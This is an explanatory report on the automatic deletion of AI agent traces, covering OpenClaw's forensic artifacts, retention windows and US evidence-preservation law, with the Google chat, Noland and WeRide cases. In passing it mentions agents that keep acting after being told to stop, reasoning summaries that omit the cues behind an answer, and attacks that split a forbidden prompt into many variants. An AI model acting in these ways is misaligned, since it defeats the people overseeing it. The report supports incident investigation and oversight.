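# Automatic deletion of AI agent traces and the need to reconstruct incidents

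## What agent traces are, how they are deleted, and when the law requires keeping evidence

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions. It may read files, run commands, send emails or query other programs, then use the results to choose its next step. An agent trace is the stored record of one run: the instructions, the context that the model received, its outputs and reasoning text, its tool calls (requests to other software) and their results. When an agent deletes the wrong folder or emails a customer list to a stranger, investigators need the trace to find out what it did and on whose instructions.

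Software deletes many agent traces before anyone looks at them, at the end of a retention window (the time for which an organization keeps a record), and some systems store no trace at all. Deleting traces by default leaves less for thieves to steal and opposing lawyers to demand, which matters because a trace can contain everything the agent read, including medical files, legal advice and private messages. But if nobody notices an incident before the trace is deleted, nobody can reconstruct it. US law requires an organization to keep evidence once a lawsuit is foreseeable, and before then mostly leaves the choice to the organization.

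### What one agent run leaves behind

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) is the most detailed study of what an agent leaves on disk when it carries out a task. It examines OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and instruct through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. Gruber and Hilgert read OpenClaw's source code, ran it on a virtual machine and copied the disk before and after each action. They then compared the two copies to see which files the action had created, changed or deleted.

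OpenClaw records the full text and time of the manager's request in a session transcript, a file on the user's machine where it adds an entry for each event. If she sent the request through Telegram, the entry also includes her name and user ID.

Before OpenClaw calls the model, it adds standing instructions, remembered facts about the user, and notes from recent days to the request. The model bases its answer on the whole assembled request, but OpenClaw does not store it, so it is the evidence an investigator is least likely to recover. Gruber and Hilgert found a report in the session index that can list which files were included, but the report does not persist reliably and may show only the latest state. The files themselves stay on disk and keep changing. If the manager later edits one by hand, the transcript does not record the edit. The company that runs the model received the assembled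 request, so it may hold the only complete copy for a while.

The model's reply can include reasoning text about the request and which tool to use. OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the provider returns, and the amount varies by provider. For current Claude and Gemini models, the provider returns a summary and an encrypted block that the user cannot read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, insightful and comprehensive, but they also cite research in which models often left out the cues that had shaped their answers. Reasoning text is therefore weaker evidence of why an agent acted than tool calls are of what it did.

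The transcript records each of those calls as two entries. The first gives the tool's name, the exact arguments and an identification number. The second has the same number and gives the output, the time and whether an error occurred. In the invoice example, the entries would show which address the agent wrote to and what the message contained. The email service has its own record of the message, so this step is the easiest to confirm from an outside source.

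With many invoices to handle, the agent may delegate some of them to a sub-agent, which works on a narrower task and reports back. OpenClaw lists each sub-agent in a registry, with its task and its start and end times. By default it deletes each entry 60 minutes after creating it, and under another setting it deletes the entry as soon as the sub-agent finishes. The sub-agent's own transcript often survives, so an investigator can still use session identifiers to link it to the parent agent. This link matters because the transcript labels the parent agent's instructions the same way as a human user's messages. Someone who missed it could blame the manager for an instruction that came from the agent.

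OpenClaw also writes runtime logs, which have a hard-coded retention window. The program deletes log files older than 24 hours when its logger starts or its logging configuration changes. These logs duplicate much of the transcript, but they also list the tools that the model had available in a run, which OpenClaw records nowhere else in full. They can also be used to check the transcript, since a tool call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that somebody tampered with the transcript. Both the tool list and this check may be lost after a day. Deleting a whole session destroys less than this log cleanup, because OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from the index.

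Running the agent again cannot regenerate a lost trace. Gruber and Hilgert kept every condition they could control the same and still got different behavior from identical requests. When asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. Behavior varies because the model samples its output partly at random, its context shifts slightly between runs, and outside services return different data.

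Gruber and Hilgert's study covers only one fast-changing program on one operating system, and they did not test whether the evidence lasts over long periods. Other agent software can leave much less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compare their study with an earlier one by Walker and colleagues, who examined Microsoft's AutoGen framework and recovered no structured record of tool calls.

### Who holds the copies, and for how long

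Records of the invoice run may be spread across several organizations. The provider, which supplies the AI system, receives the prompts and produces the outputs. The deployer, which uses the system, has whatever its own software records. Many deployers also send a copy of each step to a monitoring vendor so engineers can look for errors and delays. Outside services, such as the email host, log the requests they receive.

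OpenAI publishes its retention windows in the documentation for its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. Anthropic publishes its own on several pages, including *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *API and data retention*. Datadog, a widely used monitoring vendor, lists its windows in *Data Retention Periods*.

| Record | Who holds it | Default retention window |
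|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw sub-agent registry entry | Deployer | 60 minutes (Gruber and Hilgert) |
| OpenClaw runtime log | Deployer | 24 hours (Gruber and Hilgert) |
| Trace of an agent in production | Monitoring vendor | 15 days (Datadog) |
| Abuse-monitoring log of API prompts and responses | Provider | Up to 30 days (OpenAI) |
| API inputs and outputs | Provider | Deleted within 30 days (Anthropic) |
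| Transcript of a session on an employee's machine, in apps such as Claude Code | Provider | 6 years (Anthropic) |
| Session of an agent that the provider hosts | Provider | Until the customer deletes it (Anthropic) |

These retention periods depend on which product the customer bought, and have little to do with how much damage the agent could do. The transcript of a developer's coding session may be kept for six years, while the record of an agent that moves money through the API is kept for 30 days at most. Datadog customers can pay to keep production traces for up to 90 days, but traces of experiments for up to 365. Some tools delete traces only when a person tells them to. Salesforce's *agent trace delete* describes a command that removes the traces of trial conversations from a developer's computer. By default, the command shows what it will delete and asks for confirmation.

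Providers also keep these records for their own purposes. OpenAI uses its abuse-monitoring logs to enforce its usage policies, and a deployer should not count on them for its own investigations. OpenAI's "audit logs" cover administrative events, such as new users and changed keys, and contain no prompts or responses, according to its *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*. They could show who created the key that the invoice agent used, but not what the agent did with it.

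Some customers arrange for zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither prompts nor outputs, with exceptions that vary by provider. These customers can still keep their own copies, but a customer that keeps none will have almost nothing to examine after an incident.

These no-retention arrangements have significant exceptions. Once OpenAI approves a customer, it leaves the customer's content out of its abuse-monitoring logs and overrides any request to store a response. But features that depend on storage, including hosted agents, saved conversations and uploaded files, still store data. If a classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review. After written notice, OpenAI may also withdraw a model from a customer's arrangement to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read flagged content. Anthropic also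 excludes its hosted agents, and it may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years whatever the customer's arrangement. Neither company's arrangement covers outside tools that an agent calls, which are subject to their own policies.

In June 2026 Anthropic narrowed the arrangement further when it began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works, and a system that examines each request alone and then deletes it will miss the pattern. OpenAI accepted much of this reasoning but proposed a different remedy in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*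 (2026) contrasts the two approaches. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks across related interactions, with the content kept in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would see only the type of activity and its severity. The company hopes to catch risks such as an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop.

Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Many of its customers, especially in regulated industries, found the 30-day rule hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the monitoring records in the customer's own cloud account. Under both designs, a record exists for some time, but the provider no longer holds it. That could be an improvement for later investigations if the customer keeps the record long enough.

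How long traces need to be kept depends on the detection delay, the time between an agent's act and the moment someone notices it and stops deletion. Suppose the invoice agent sent one customer's balance to another, and the deployer used Datadog's default retention period and an API with ordinary retention. If the customer complains the same afternoon, nearly everything survives. By day 20, the sub-agent registry entry and the Datadog trace are gone, and the runtime log probably is too, but the provider may still have the prompts. By day 40, the provider has normally deleted the prompts too, and investigators have to rely on the transcript on the manager's machine and the email host's records.

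### When the law requires keeping evidence

Deleting records on a schedule is ordinarily lawful in the United States. The Supreme Court accepted this in a case about far more suspicious deletion than the invoice example. In 2001, as the energy company Enron's financial troubles became public, its auditor Arthur Andersen told employees to destroy documents under the firm's retention policy. A jury convicted the firm of corruptly persuading others to withhold documents from an official proceeding. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, Chief Justice Rehnquist (2005) wrote for a unanimous Court that reversed the conviction. According to Mondaq's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, the Court held that the crime requires consciousness of wrongdoing and a particular official proceeding in mind.

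The Court also said that retention policies "are common in business". It added that a manager does nothing wrongful by telling staff to comply with a valid policy "under ordinary circumstances" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2005). But as Mondaq's *Arthur Andersen's Victory* points out, the Court only corrected a faulty jury instruction under a single statute and never found that the shredding was proper.

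Once an organization reasonably anticipates litigation, it has a legal duty to keep relevant evidence, known as the duty to preserve. A leading statement of this duty comes from *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, a discrimination suit that Laura Zubulake brought against her employer, the bank UBS. UBS had failed to preserve backup tapes that might have contained relevant emails. District Judge Scheindlin (2003) ruled that a party that reasonably anticipates litigation "must suspend its routine document retention/destruction policy" (quoted in the commentary *Zubulake IV*) and put a "litigation hold" in place. She refused to tell the jury that it could hold the missing tapes against UBS, but ordered the bank to pay for questioning witnesses again.

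A litigation hold, or legal hold, is an instruction that suspends deletion of the records relevant to a dispute or investigation. The law firm Reed Smith advises that the notice should name the messaging apps that employees use and tell them to switch off automatic deletion at once. That step was at issue when three federal judges considered Google's chats, which were deleted after 24 hours. With agent traces, a notice to employees may achieve very little, because no employee deletes them. An engineer has to extend the monitoring vendor's retention period or export the traces, and also stop the agent software from deleting its own files. Scheindlin suggested that one way to comply is to take a mirror image of the computer system when the duty begins and keep later documents separately, which suits agents rather well. An image of an agent's memory and configuration files is the nearest substitute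 for the context that OpenClaw never stored, if it is made soon enough.

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that one had a duty to preserve. For electronic records in federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the consequences. EDRM's *Rule 37* reproduces the current version, in force since December 2015, with the drafting committee's explanatory note. A judge applying the rule first decides whether the party should have kept the information because litigation was under way or anticipated. The rule relies on the duty to preserve that courts had already developed and does not create a new one. The committee warned judges against hindsight, since early warnings often reveal little about the eventual lawsuit. A separate legal requirement to keep a record, under a financial regulation for example, does not by itself prove a duty toward the other side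 in a particular suit.

Next, the information must have been lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. The committee did not expect perfection. It told judges to consider a party's resources and experience with litigation, and to excuse losses from events such as a flood or a failed cloud service, although judges may ask whether the party knew of the risk and guarded against it. The routine, good-faith operation of a computer system also counts in the party's favor, but once litigation is expected, reasonable steps may include interrupting that routine. A company that could have saved a trace by changing one setting would have trouble arguing that saving it took too much effort.

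Under the last of these threshold tests, the court should take no further measures if the party can restore the information or replace it from another source. This test could protect many deployers, because an agent run leaves copies with several organizations. But most of those copies are deleted on their own schedules, and a provider that receives a request in the third month will normally have nothing left. A replacement may also be partial. For example, the email host may be able to prove that the agent sent a message but not show what led it to do so.

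If the loss meets all these tests, the remedy depends on the harm and the party's state of mind. If the loss prejudices the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". For example, it might exclude a related piece of evidence or let both sides tell the jury about the loss. The court may impose the heaviest sanctions only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information in the litigation. The judge may then infer that the lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it (an adverse inference), permit or require the jury to infer this, dismiss the case, or enter a default judgment.

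Even gross negligence is not enough for these sanctions. Some federal courts had allowed adverse inferences for negligence, but the committee rejected that approach in the note that EDRM reproduces. The committee reasoned that a party that destroys evidence on purpose probably expected it to hurt its case, while evidence lost through negligence might have favored either side. A judge who finds intent does not need to find prejudice separately, but also does not have to impose the heaviest sanctions if the lost material was unimportant.

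For the invoice agent, small differences in timing can change the result under this rule. If the customer threatens to sue on day 10 and the deployer lets the monitoring vendor delete the trace on day 15, the deployer had a duty to preserve the trace and five days to act. Unless other copies can replace the trace, a court could order measures to cure the harm, and could go further if it found that somebody deliberately allowed the deletion. If the customer first complains on day 40, the deployer has lost the same trace, but Rule 37(e) does not apply because the trace was deleted before any duty to preserve it arose. The rule thus gives a deployer no reason to choose a retention window longer than its detection delay, and an organization that is slow to notice its agents' mistakes will often lose the evidence lawfully.

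## Google's 24-hour chats before three federal judges

For years Google deleted its internal chats after 24 hours, and it continued to do so while defending itself against antitrust suits. Three federal judges examined the practice between 2023 and 2025. James Donato in San Francisco heard a case about the Play Store, Google's Android app store. Amit Mehta in Washington heard the Justice Department's case about internet search, and Leonie Brinkema in Virginia heard the department's case about advertising technology. All three criticized Google, but only Donato imposed a sanction.

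Software automatically deleted the messages at Google every day unless somebody stepped in. Agent software and monitoring vendors delete traces the same way.

### How the chats disappeared

The Justice Department's *Memorandum in Support of the United States' Motion for Sanctions Against Google* (2023), filed in the search case, describes a chat system in which every conversation had a history setting. With history on, Google kept the messages for 30 days to 18 months, depending on the kind of chat. With history off, the system permanently deleted them after 24 hours, and employees called such conversations "off the record". History was off by default in most chats, including all conversations between two people. An employee could switch it on for a particular chat, but this preserved only later messages. An employee who realized partway through a conversation that it mattered to a lawsuit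 would have had to copy the earlier messages manually before they were deleted. Google's administrators could change the default for the whole company and stop employees from overriding it.

Google's staff gave more than one reason for this design. A 2018 slide deck described the choice between on and off the record as a way for employees to "manage the privacy of their conversations". In a training exercise, a colleague has watched a prototype crash 14 times in one night and wants to send the team lead an exasperated email. One possible answer is to chat off the record instead. The feedback calls this "better than sending the email, but not without risk", because Google does not retain such chats as it does email, but anyone in the chat can copy and save them. That exercise appears to be about office embarrassment, but other documents concern lawsuits. In September 2019, somebody at Google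 wrote in a design document that people "don't want chat to be discoverable", meaning available to the other side in a lawsuit. In *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)*, Edelman quotes a filing from the advertising case, according to which Google's stated goal was to avoid having sensitive communications "discovered by an adversary and used against" it.

A company may ordinarily delete records on a schedule before a dispute begins, as the Arthur Andersen ruling accepted. Google got into trouble for how it handled its default of deleting chats after 24 hours once it expected to be sued.

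### Leaving deletion on during the lawsuits

The Justice Department said Google's duty to preserve evidence in the search case began in May 2019. By then, Google was withholding documents on the ground that its lawyers had prepared them for the department's investigation. That protection applies only when litigation is foreseeable, so the department argued that if Google foresaw a lawsuit when it withheld documents, it also had a duty to preserve evidence. The department added that this duty began no later than August 30, 2019, when Google received a formal demand for information.

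That October, the department sent Google a questionnaire about its electronic records, asking what employees actually did as well as what the policies required. Google replied in November that it had put in place a legal hold that "suspends auto-deletion". The hold preserved chats that already had history on, but the statement was untrue for chats with history off, which Google left on the 24-hour deletion schedule.

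Google relied on employees under a legal hold to turn history on whenever a conversation touched on the subject of the hold, as it had told them to do. Each person had to recognize in the middle of a chat that a topic was relevant, remember to change the setting, and do the same in the next chat. Google never checked whether anybody did. Two executives, Jamie Rosenberg and Jim Kolotouros, testified that they had kept history off throughout their time at the company. Margaret Lam, who worked on Google's revenue-sharing agreements with phone makers, testified that she had been left to choose which chats to save and had "no idea" what was relevant.

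Genaro Lopez, Google's head of information governance, testified that the company was able to turn chat history on by default for every employee under a litigation hold. It did not do so. Google had no separate written policy for chats until November 2020, a few weeks after the Justice Department sued, and that policy kept the rule of deleting history-off messages after 24 hours.

Google's opponents took a long time to learn of the deletions because outsiders cannot see which of a company's messages are gone. In the spring of 2022, government lawyers noticed that Google had handed over only several hundred chats, although its employees constantly chatted about relevant matters. Google replied that it had followed the agreed review process. The government learned more only after the plaintiffs in the Play Store litigation asked Donato for sanctions in October 2022. The government wrote to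 Google in November and December and got no answer. On January 11, 2023, Google acknowledged that history-off chats were subject to deletion within 24 hours and that a legal hold did not automatically preserve them.

Google agreed on February 7, 2023 to stop deleting the chats, and did so about two days later. According to the Justice Department, it had been required to stop for nearly four years.

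### What Donato found in the Play Store litigation

The Play Store litigation began on August 13, 2020, when Google removed the game Fortnite from its store. The game's maker, Epic Games, had added its own payment system to avoid Google's 30 percent fee. Epic sued the same day, and the court combined its case with similar complaints from app developers, consumers and state attorneys general.

Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* collects the filings on the missing chats and quotes both sides. Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps and that the federal rule on lost electronic evidence "does not call for perfection". It also denied that the plaintiffs had been harmed. They had received a "massive corpus of contracts, emails, presentations, strategy documents, and transactional data", and Google said they had not explained why chats would contain anything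 that these did not. Legal Dive reported that Google also publicly told the news site CNET that the deleted messages were not substantive and that any suggestion it had failed to preserve evidence was "simply wrong".

The plaintiffs answered that people write differently when they expect no record. They argued that chats were as substantive as email and often more candid, so even a large number of emails could not replace them. This seems the better argument, because Google's own training had told employees that an off-the-record chat was better than an email for venting frustration. If employees followed that advice, the emails would not contain the same remarks.

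Donato held hearings in January 2023 and issued his findings in March. He concluded that Google had not taken reasonable steps to preserve chats. The company was technically able to keep the chats of everyone under a hold but chose not to, and it did "nothing in the way of auditing or monitoring". He found that the employees who received the hold notice were "unable or unwilling" to follow its instructions on chats.

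Donato found that Google had "intended to subvert the discovery process" and had allowed the chats to disappear to deprive the other side of them. That finding made the heaviest sanctions available. No one at Google had stated this purpose for the 24-hour rule in this case, so he had to infer it from conduct. Surviving messages helped him do so, including some from chats in which history happened to be on. In February 2023 he also ordered Google to search backup files for phrases such as "history off". One employee mentioned being on a legal hold but still preferred to "keep chat history off". When another asked a group whether they wanted history on, a colleague replied "NO". In one chat the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, began a substantive discussion, asked to switch the group to history off, and nine seconds later apparently tried to delete the request. He could not explain why when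 questioned under oath.

These exchanges show that people at several levels of the company, including some who knew they were under a hold, understood the deletion rule and valued it as protection from lawyers. They don't show what the lost messages contained. Without these exchanges, Google could more easily have presented the 24-hour rule as routine housekeeping that nobody had thought to switch off.

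Google's lack of candor also counted against it. At the first case management conference, in October 2020, it had assured Donato that it was taking all appropriate steps to preserve evidence. He said from the bench that if Google did not intend to keep the chats, "they should have told me about that in October of 2020". He also found that the company had been "not truthful" when it claimed that it could not change the default for individual employees. If a company discloses at the outset that it plans to keep deleting some class of records, the court and the opposing party can object while most of the evidence still exists.

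Donato ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' reasonable legal fees and costs for raising the issue, including the motion and the hearings. He put off any further sanction until the parties had finished gathering evidence, because a remedy had to be proportionate and he reasoned that the plaintiffs would then be better able to say what they were missing. He acknowledged their "dilemma of trying to prove the contents of what Google has deleted".

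### The instruction to the Epic jury

The plaintiffs asked for a permissive adverse inference, which the jury would be free to draw or reject. Google called this severe and argued that the plaintiffs had offered only "rank speculation" about the contents of the chats. It said most of the events in question predated the lawsuit, so it had been free to delete messages about them. It also argued that antitrust law focuses on the effects of a company's conduct, which made candid remarks about motive less important. Donato sided with the plaintiffs before trial. By then the other plaintiffs were settling, and Epic went to trial alone in November 2023.

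At trial, Emily Garber, one of Google's in-house lawyers, described what she called "fake privilege", in which employees copied a lawyer into messages because they believed this would help keep them confidential. Donato raised the possibility of a mandatory inference, which the jury would have had to draw. He called Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, to testify without the jury present, and found that Walker had not investigated the chat problem. According to Edelman, Donato called the episode the "most serious and disturbing evidence" of deliberate suppression that he had seen in a decade as a judge.

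Donato still kept the permissive version. The Northern District of California's *Final Jury Instructions for Epic Trial* (2023) is more than fifty pages long and covers the chats in two sentences. He told the jurors that they had seen evidence that Google Chat messages "were deleted with the intent to prevent their use in litigation", and that they could infer that the messages contained evidence that would have been unfavorable to Google.

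The jury found for Epic on every claim put to it. Nobody can tell how much the instruction contributed, because the verdict did not record whether the jurors drew the inference. They also heard forty-five witnesses and saw more than three hundred documents, many of them about Google's payments to phone makers and game developers. Google asked for a new trial, partly because of the instruction. Donato denied the request in the Northern District of California's *Order re Google's Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law* (2024). He wrote that he could properly have made the inference mandatory but had taken the "conservative approach", and that both sides had been able to argue about the chats to the jury.

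To be fair to Google, Donato had barred Epic from arguing to the jury about Google's conduct before August 2020 (the month of the lawsuit), according to the same order. Google had been deleting chats daily for years by then, but Epic could not ask the jury to hold those years against the company.

Google appealed, and in July 2025 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld both the verdict that followed the chat instruction and the order requiring Google to change its practices, in an opinion by McKeown (2025), *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*. But an appeals court can uphold a verdict without endorsing every jury instruction, so Donato's own orders remain the better authority on when a deletion default justifies an adverse inference.

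### The same chats in the Justice Department's cases

At least nine of the employees whose records mattered in the Play Store litigation were also potential witnesses in the search case. The Justice Department filed a motion in February 2023, days after Google agreed to stop the deletion, asking Mehta to find that Google had destroyed evidence and to hold a hearing on the penalty.

It argued that Google had to suspend routine deletion once it expected litigation, which courts regard as one of the simplest steps in preserving electronic evidence. It also argued that Google could not pass that obligation to its employees, because Google had designed the system and controlled the default, and that the government had lost evidence it could not get elsewhere, because executives talked most freely in the lost chats.

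Google replied that the practice was no secret. The Justice Department's *The United States' Reply in Support of Its Motion for Sanctions* (2023) sets out this defense to rebut it. Google pointed to letters it had sent Texas investigators before the search suit, a December 2021 filing in the Play Store litigation, exchanges with the department in a separate investigation, and the public help pages for its chat product. It argued that the government should have complained sooner, since the parties had finished gathering evidence by February 2023. It also argued that its approach was reasonable. Google had told employees under a hold to turn history on for relevant conversations, and had determined that history-off chats were "less likely to be substantive".

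Google's claim of disclosure had some merit. The Texas investigators had understood that Google told people under a hold to mark their chats as on the record, and correspondence in the separate federal investigation noted that Google did not collect unmarked chats. A careful reader could have inferred that the unmarked chats were at risk. But in the search case itself, Google had stated in writing that its hold suspended automatic deletion. The department argued that it was entitled to rely on that statement and had no duty to search other lawsuits and help pages for signs that it was false. It added that nothing Google sent in the separate federal investigation had explained that history was off by default, that the system deleted such chats every 24 hours, or that turning history on did not preserve earlier messages. The department conceded that one of the Texas letters described some of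 the chat settings, but the letter left out the point about earlier messages.

Google's other defense, that the deleted chats were probably unimportant, is also weak, because nobody can test a company's judgment about a whole class of records once the company has deleted them. The government had already received some evidence against this defense. In March 2023 Google handed over nearly 20,000 chats that it had first produced for the Play Store plaintiffs. In one of them, an Android strategy executive wrote that she discussed revenue-sharing agreements "all day" with history off, though she knew she was under several legal holds. Those agreements were central to the search case.

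In August 2024 Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He never decided who was right about the chats, and he declined to impose sanctions over them because sanctions would not have changed the ruling. Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* quotes his remark that he was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid leaving written evidence for regulators and opponents in court. He also wrote that Google had trained its employees, "rather effectively", not to create bad evidence. He ended his discussion of the subject by warning that a company that leaves it to employees to identify and preserve relevant evidence does so at its own peril, and that Google might not be so lucky next time.

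The issue came up again within weeks. Koenig (2024), in *Va. Ad Tech Judge Warns Google Over Chat Deletion*, reported that at a hearing in late August, Brinkema left open the possibility of an adverse inference in the advertising case. The trial began in September, and in April 2025 she ruled that Google had illegally monopolized two markets in advertising technology. Like Mehta, she based her conclusion on the surviving evidence and saw no need for an adverse inference. She wrote that Google's disregard of the rules on preserving evidence "may well be sanctionable", but she did not impose sanctions in that ruling.

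### Why the consequences differed

None of the three judges accepted Google's account of its conduct as an adequate excuse, and neither Mehta nor Brinkema found that Google had met its duty to preserve the chats. Their responses differed mostly because of who decided each case, and when. Epic's claims went to a jury, so Donato had to settle before the verdict what the jurors could infer from the missing messages. Mehta and Brinkema decided the facts themselves, so they could work through the surviving evidence first. By the time they considered the chats, the plaintiffs had already won the points that mattered.

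An adverse inference makes up for missing evidence, so a plaintiff who wins without the deleted messages doesn't need one. The result is still a little uncomfortable, because Google deleted the same kinds of messages in all three cases and, where the government's other evidence was strong, received only harsh words for the deletion. A company might conclude that it has little to lose by deleting messages. The other side may be unable to prove its case without them, and if it wins anyway, the judge may see no reason to impose a sanction.

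That calculation has limits. Google could not know in advance that its surviving emails would be enough to prove the case against it, and a judge who thought the case was close would have had every reason to rule on the deleted chats. The findings have also come up in later disputes. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* describes a May 2025 letter in which private plaintiffs in New York quoted all three judges and asked permission to seek their own adverse inference over the same practice.

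An agent incident is likely to be more like the close case. In the antitrust trials, years of contracts and emails could show what Google had done even without the chats. After an agent incident, outside records can seldom replace the whole trace, so a court would have less reason to call the loss of the trace harmless.

Google chose the 24-hour default before these disputes arose, and no judge sanctioned it for that choice. Donato excluded the years before August 2020 from Epic's argument. He faulted Google for leaving the default on after it had a duty to turn it off, and for relying on hundreds of separate decisions by employees when a single change by an administrator would have been enough.

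The starting date also depends on the dispute. Suppose two Google executives had chatted in January 2020 about payments to phone makers. The Epic jury could not have considered the loss of that chat, because Epic had not yet sued, but Google had a duty to preserve it for the Justice Department's case, because the search investigation had been under way for months. A company that faces several disputes has to apply the earliest date that covers a record, and a system that deletes everything after a day does not separate out the records the company must keep.

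A company that deploys agents would find it even harder to shift responsibility to its employees, because they usually can't turn on history for individual runs. If it let its monitoring vendor keep automatically deleting traces for months after a customer threatened to sue, it could hardly argue that it had trusted employees to save the right ones.

Proving intent might be harder, though. Donato had messages in which people discussed the deletion and welcomed it, while a deployer that forgets about a vendor's default will probably leave no such messages. Forgetting is only negligence, which is not enough for an adverse inference. But once somebody has pointed out the problem, a deployer can no longer claim to have overlooked it. Google couldn't make that claim after the Play Store plaintiffs filed their motion for sanctions, yet it went on deleting chats for almost four months.

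## People who turned on disappearing messages during a dispute

Google was already deleting its chats every day when Epic sued, so Judge Donato had to work out why the company had not changed a setting. A judge's task is easier when someone installs a disappearing-message app just after learning of an investigation. Lawyers call tools that delete messages after a set time ephemeral messaging. Between 2018 and 2024, federal judges ruled on evidence lost in four disputes. The causes ranged from a coordinated effort to destroy messages to a phone setting that its owner never changed.

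### Signal, one day after a subpoena came to light

James Noland ran Success By Health, which sold coffee and supplements through a network of affiliates. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, was secretly investigating whether it was a pyramid scheme. Around May 15, 2019, the bank Wells Fargo accidentally told Noland that the FTC had subpoenaed his financial records. The next day he invited his leadership team to install Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically.

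According to the judge's order in *FTC v. Noland* (U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, 2021), the FTC later obtained 7,507 messages from the team's WhatsApp group, all but two of them sent by May 16. After that, the leaders told each other and their staff to use Signal, or the encrypted email service ProtonMail, for "anything sensitive".

On May 29 the FTC told Noland's lawyer that Noland and the company should suspend any routine destruction of records. The judge ruled that the duty to preserve began that day, 13 days after the team installed Signal. Noland said he had thought the investigation was over because the FTC had not taken up his offer to cooperate. But the test is whether a reasonable person in his position would have foreseen litigation, and he knew about the subpoena and the FTC's request.

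The FTC sued in January 2020, and the court ordered the defendants to hand over their business messages, including encrypted ones. In February, an FTC lawyer asked Noland, who was under oath, whether he used any encrypted app for the business. He mentioned Verizon and WhatsApp but not Signal. In August, the day before handing over their phones for copying, all four defendants deleted the Signal app without telling their own lawyers. Forensic specialists could not recover any messages. The lawyers then asked 22 employees and affiliates for their copies, and the ten who replied had none.

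The defendants said Signal had been deleting their messages automatically all along. The FTC doubted this, but the judge found that whether it was true didn't affect whether the defendants had lost evidence or had failed to take reasonable steps to keep it. The judge treated choosing an automatic setting the same as deleting the messages by hand.

The judge called the timing of the installation "the most decisive factor" on intent. The defendants said they switched because associates of a former colleague were hacking them. They had obtained an injunction against that colleague in December 2018, but an FTC investigator searched the documents they had produced and found no mention of such hacking around May 2019. One defendant recalled more generally wanting to send things like driver's licenses and family photos securely. Another said he had worried about hacking since 2016 or 2017, which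 hardly explains why the team switched apps the day after Noland learned of the subpoena. The judge added that if Noland had switched for an innocent reason, he could easily have said so when the FTC's lawyer asked.

Installing Signal did not violate the duty to preserve evidence, because that duty had not yet begun, so Rule 37(e) did not cover any messages the app erased in those first 13 days. The judge used the installation only as evidence of the defendants' intent in letting later messages disappear.

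The judge granted the FTC's request for an adverse inference, presuming that the lost messages were unfavorable to the defendants. The judge rejected the defendants' argument that the loss did little harm because most of the evidence was public, and pointed out that courts had imposed stronger sanctions for similar conduct.

### Email deletion that continued after a court order

One of those stronger sanctions came in *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang* (2020), a dispute between two self-driving car companies in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. WeRide sued in November 2018 over the alleged theft of its source code. The defendants eventually included its former chief executive Jing Wang, its former head of hardware Kun Huang, and their new company, AllRide. WeRide believed its code was running in a car that AllRide showed in a promotional video that October. Judge Edward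 Davila called the amount of evidence that AllRide admitted destroying "staggering".

AllRide lost most of its email through an ordinary server setting. Microsoft's default kept messages for two years before archiving them. When AllRide set up its server in July 2018, a co-founder had the company set it to delete everything after 90 days instead. AllRide said the change saved a few hundred dollars a month. After WeRide sued, Huang's lawyer sent AllRide a legal hold notice, and three executives met to discuss it but left the setting on. In March 2019 Davila issued an injunction barring AllRide from deleting relevant records, but the server kept deleting email until about June 17.

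In April, a month after the injunction, Wang told AllRide that it had "better try" DingTalk, a workplace messaging app. DingTalk can delete messages after the recipient reads them, and AllRide's staff began using this feature. Wang testified that he liked the app because it was "more secure". AllRide also deleted two of Wang's email accounts after WeRide sued and his wife's account after the injunction. It kept wiping the laptops of departing employees until August or September.

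AllRide said it discovered the mass deletion in mid-June, but it did not tell the court until the night before a hearing in August. In the meantime, WeRide argued motions to obtain documents that no longer existed.

The evidence of intent was less direct against AllRide than against Noland. A neutral forensic firm could not tell whether AllRide had chosen the 90-day setting on purpose, because employees gave inconsistent accounts. The firm did not investigate whether AllRide had destroyed email because of the lawsuit. Davila based his finding of intent on "the totality of the circumstances", citing a pattern of destruction that started when AllRide was founded and continued after the injunction. He only had to find that intent was more likely than not, a standard the parties had disputed. Other trial judges in the region had required clearer proof before ending a case.

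The dates were stronger evidence against Huang, and Davila connected each of his deletions to an event in the dispute. Huang returned a working laptop to an Apple store for a gift card on the day WeRide sent Wang a letter threatening to sue. He altered source code on another laptop between the injunction and the deadline for surrendering that laptop.

Davila struck out the defendants' answers to the lawsuit and directed the clerk to enter their default, so they lost the chance to contest the claims at trial. Lawyers call this a terminating sanction. He also ordered them to pay WeRide's costs for the dispute over the evidence. AllRide had asked for a permissive adverse inference instead, like the one the Epic jury later received, but Davila called its proposal "far too mild and vague".

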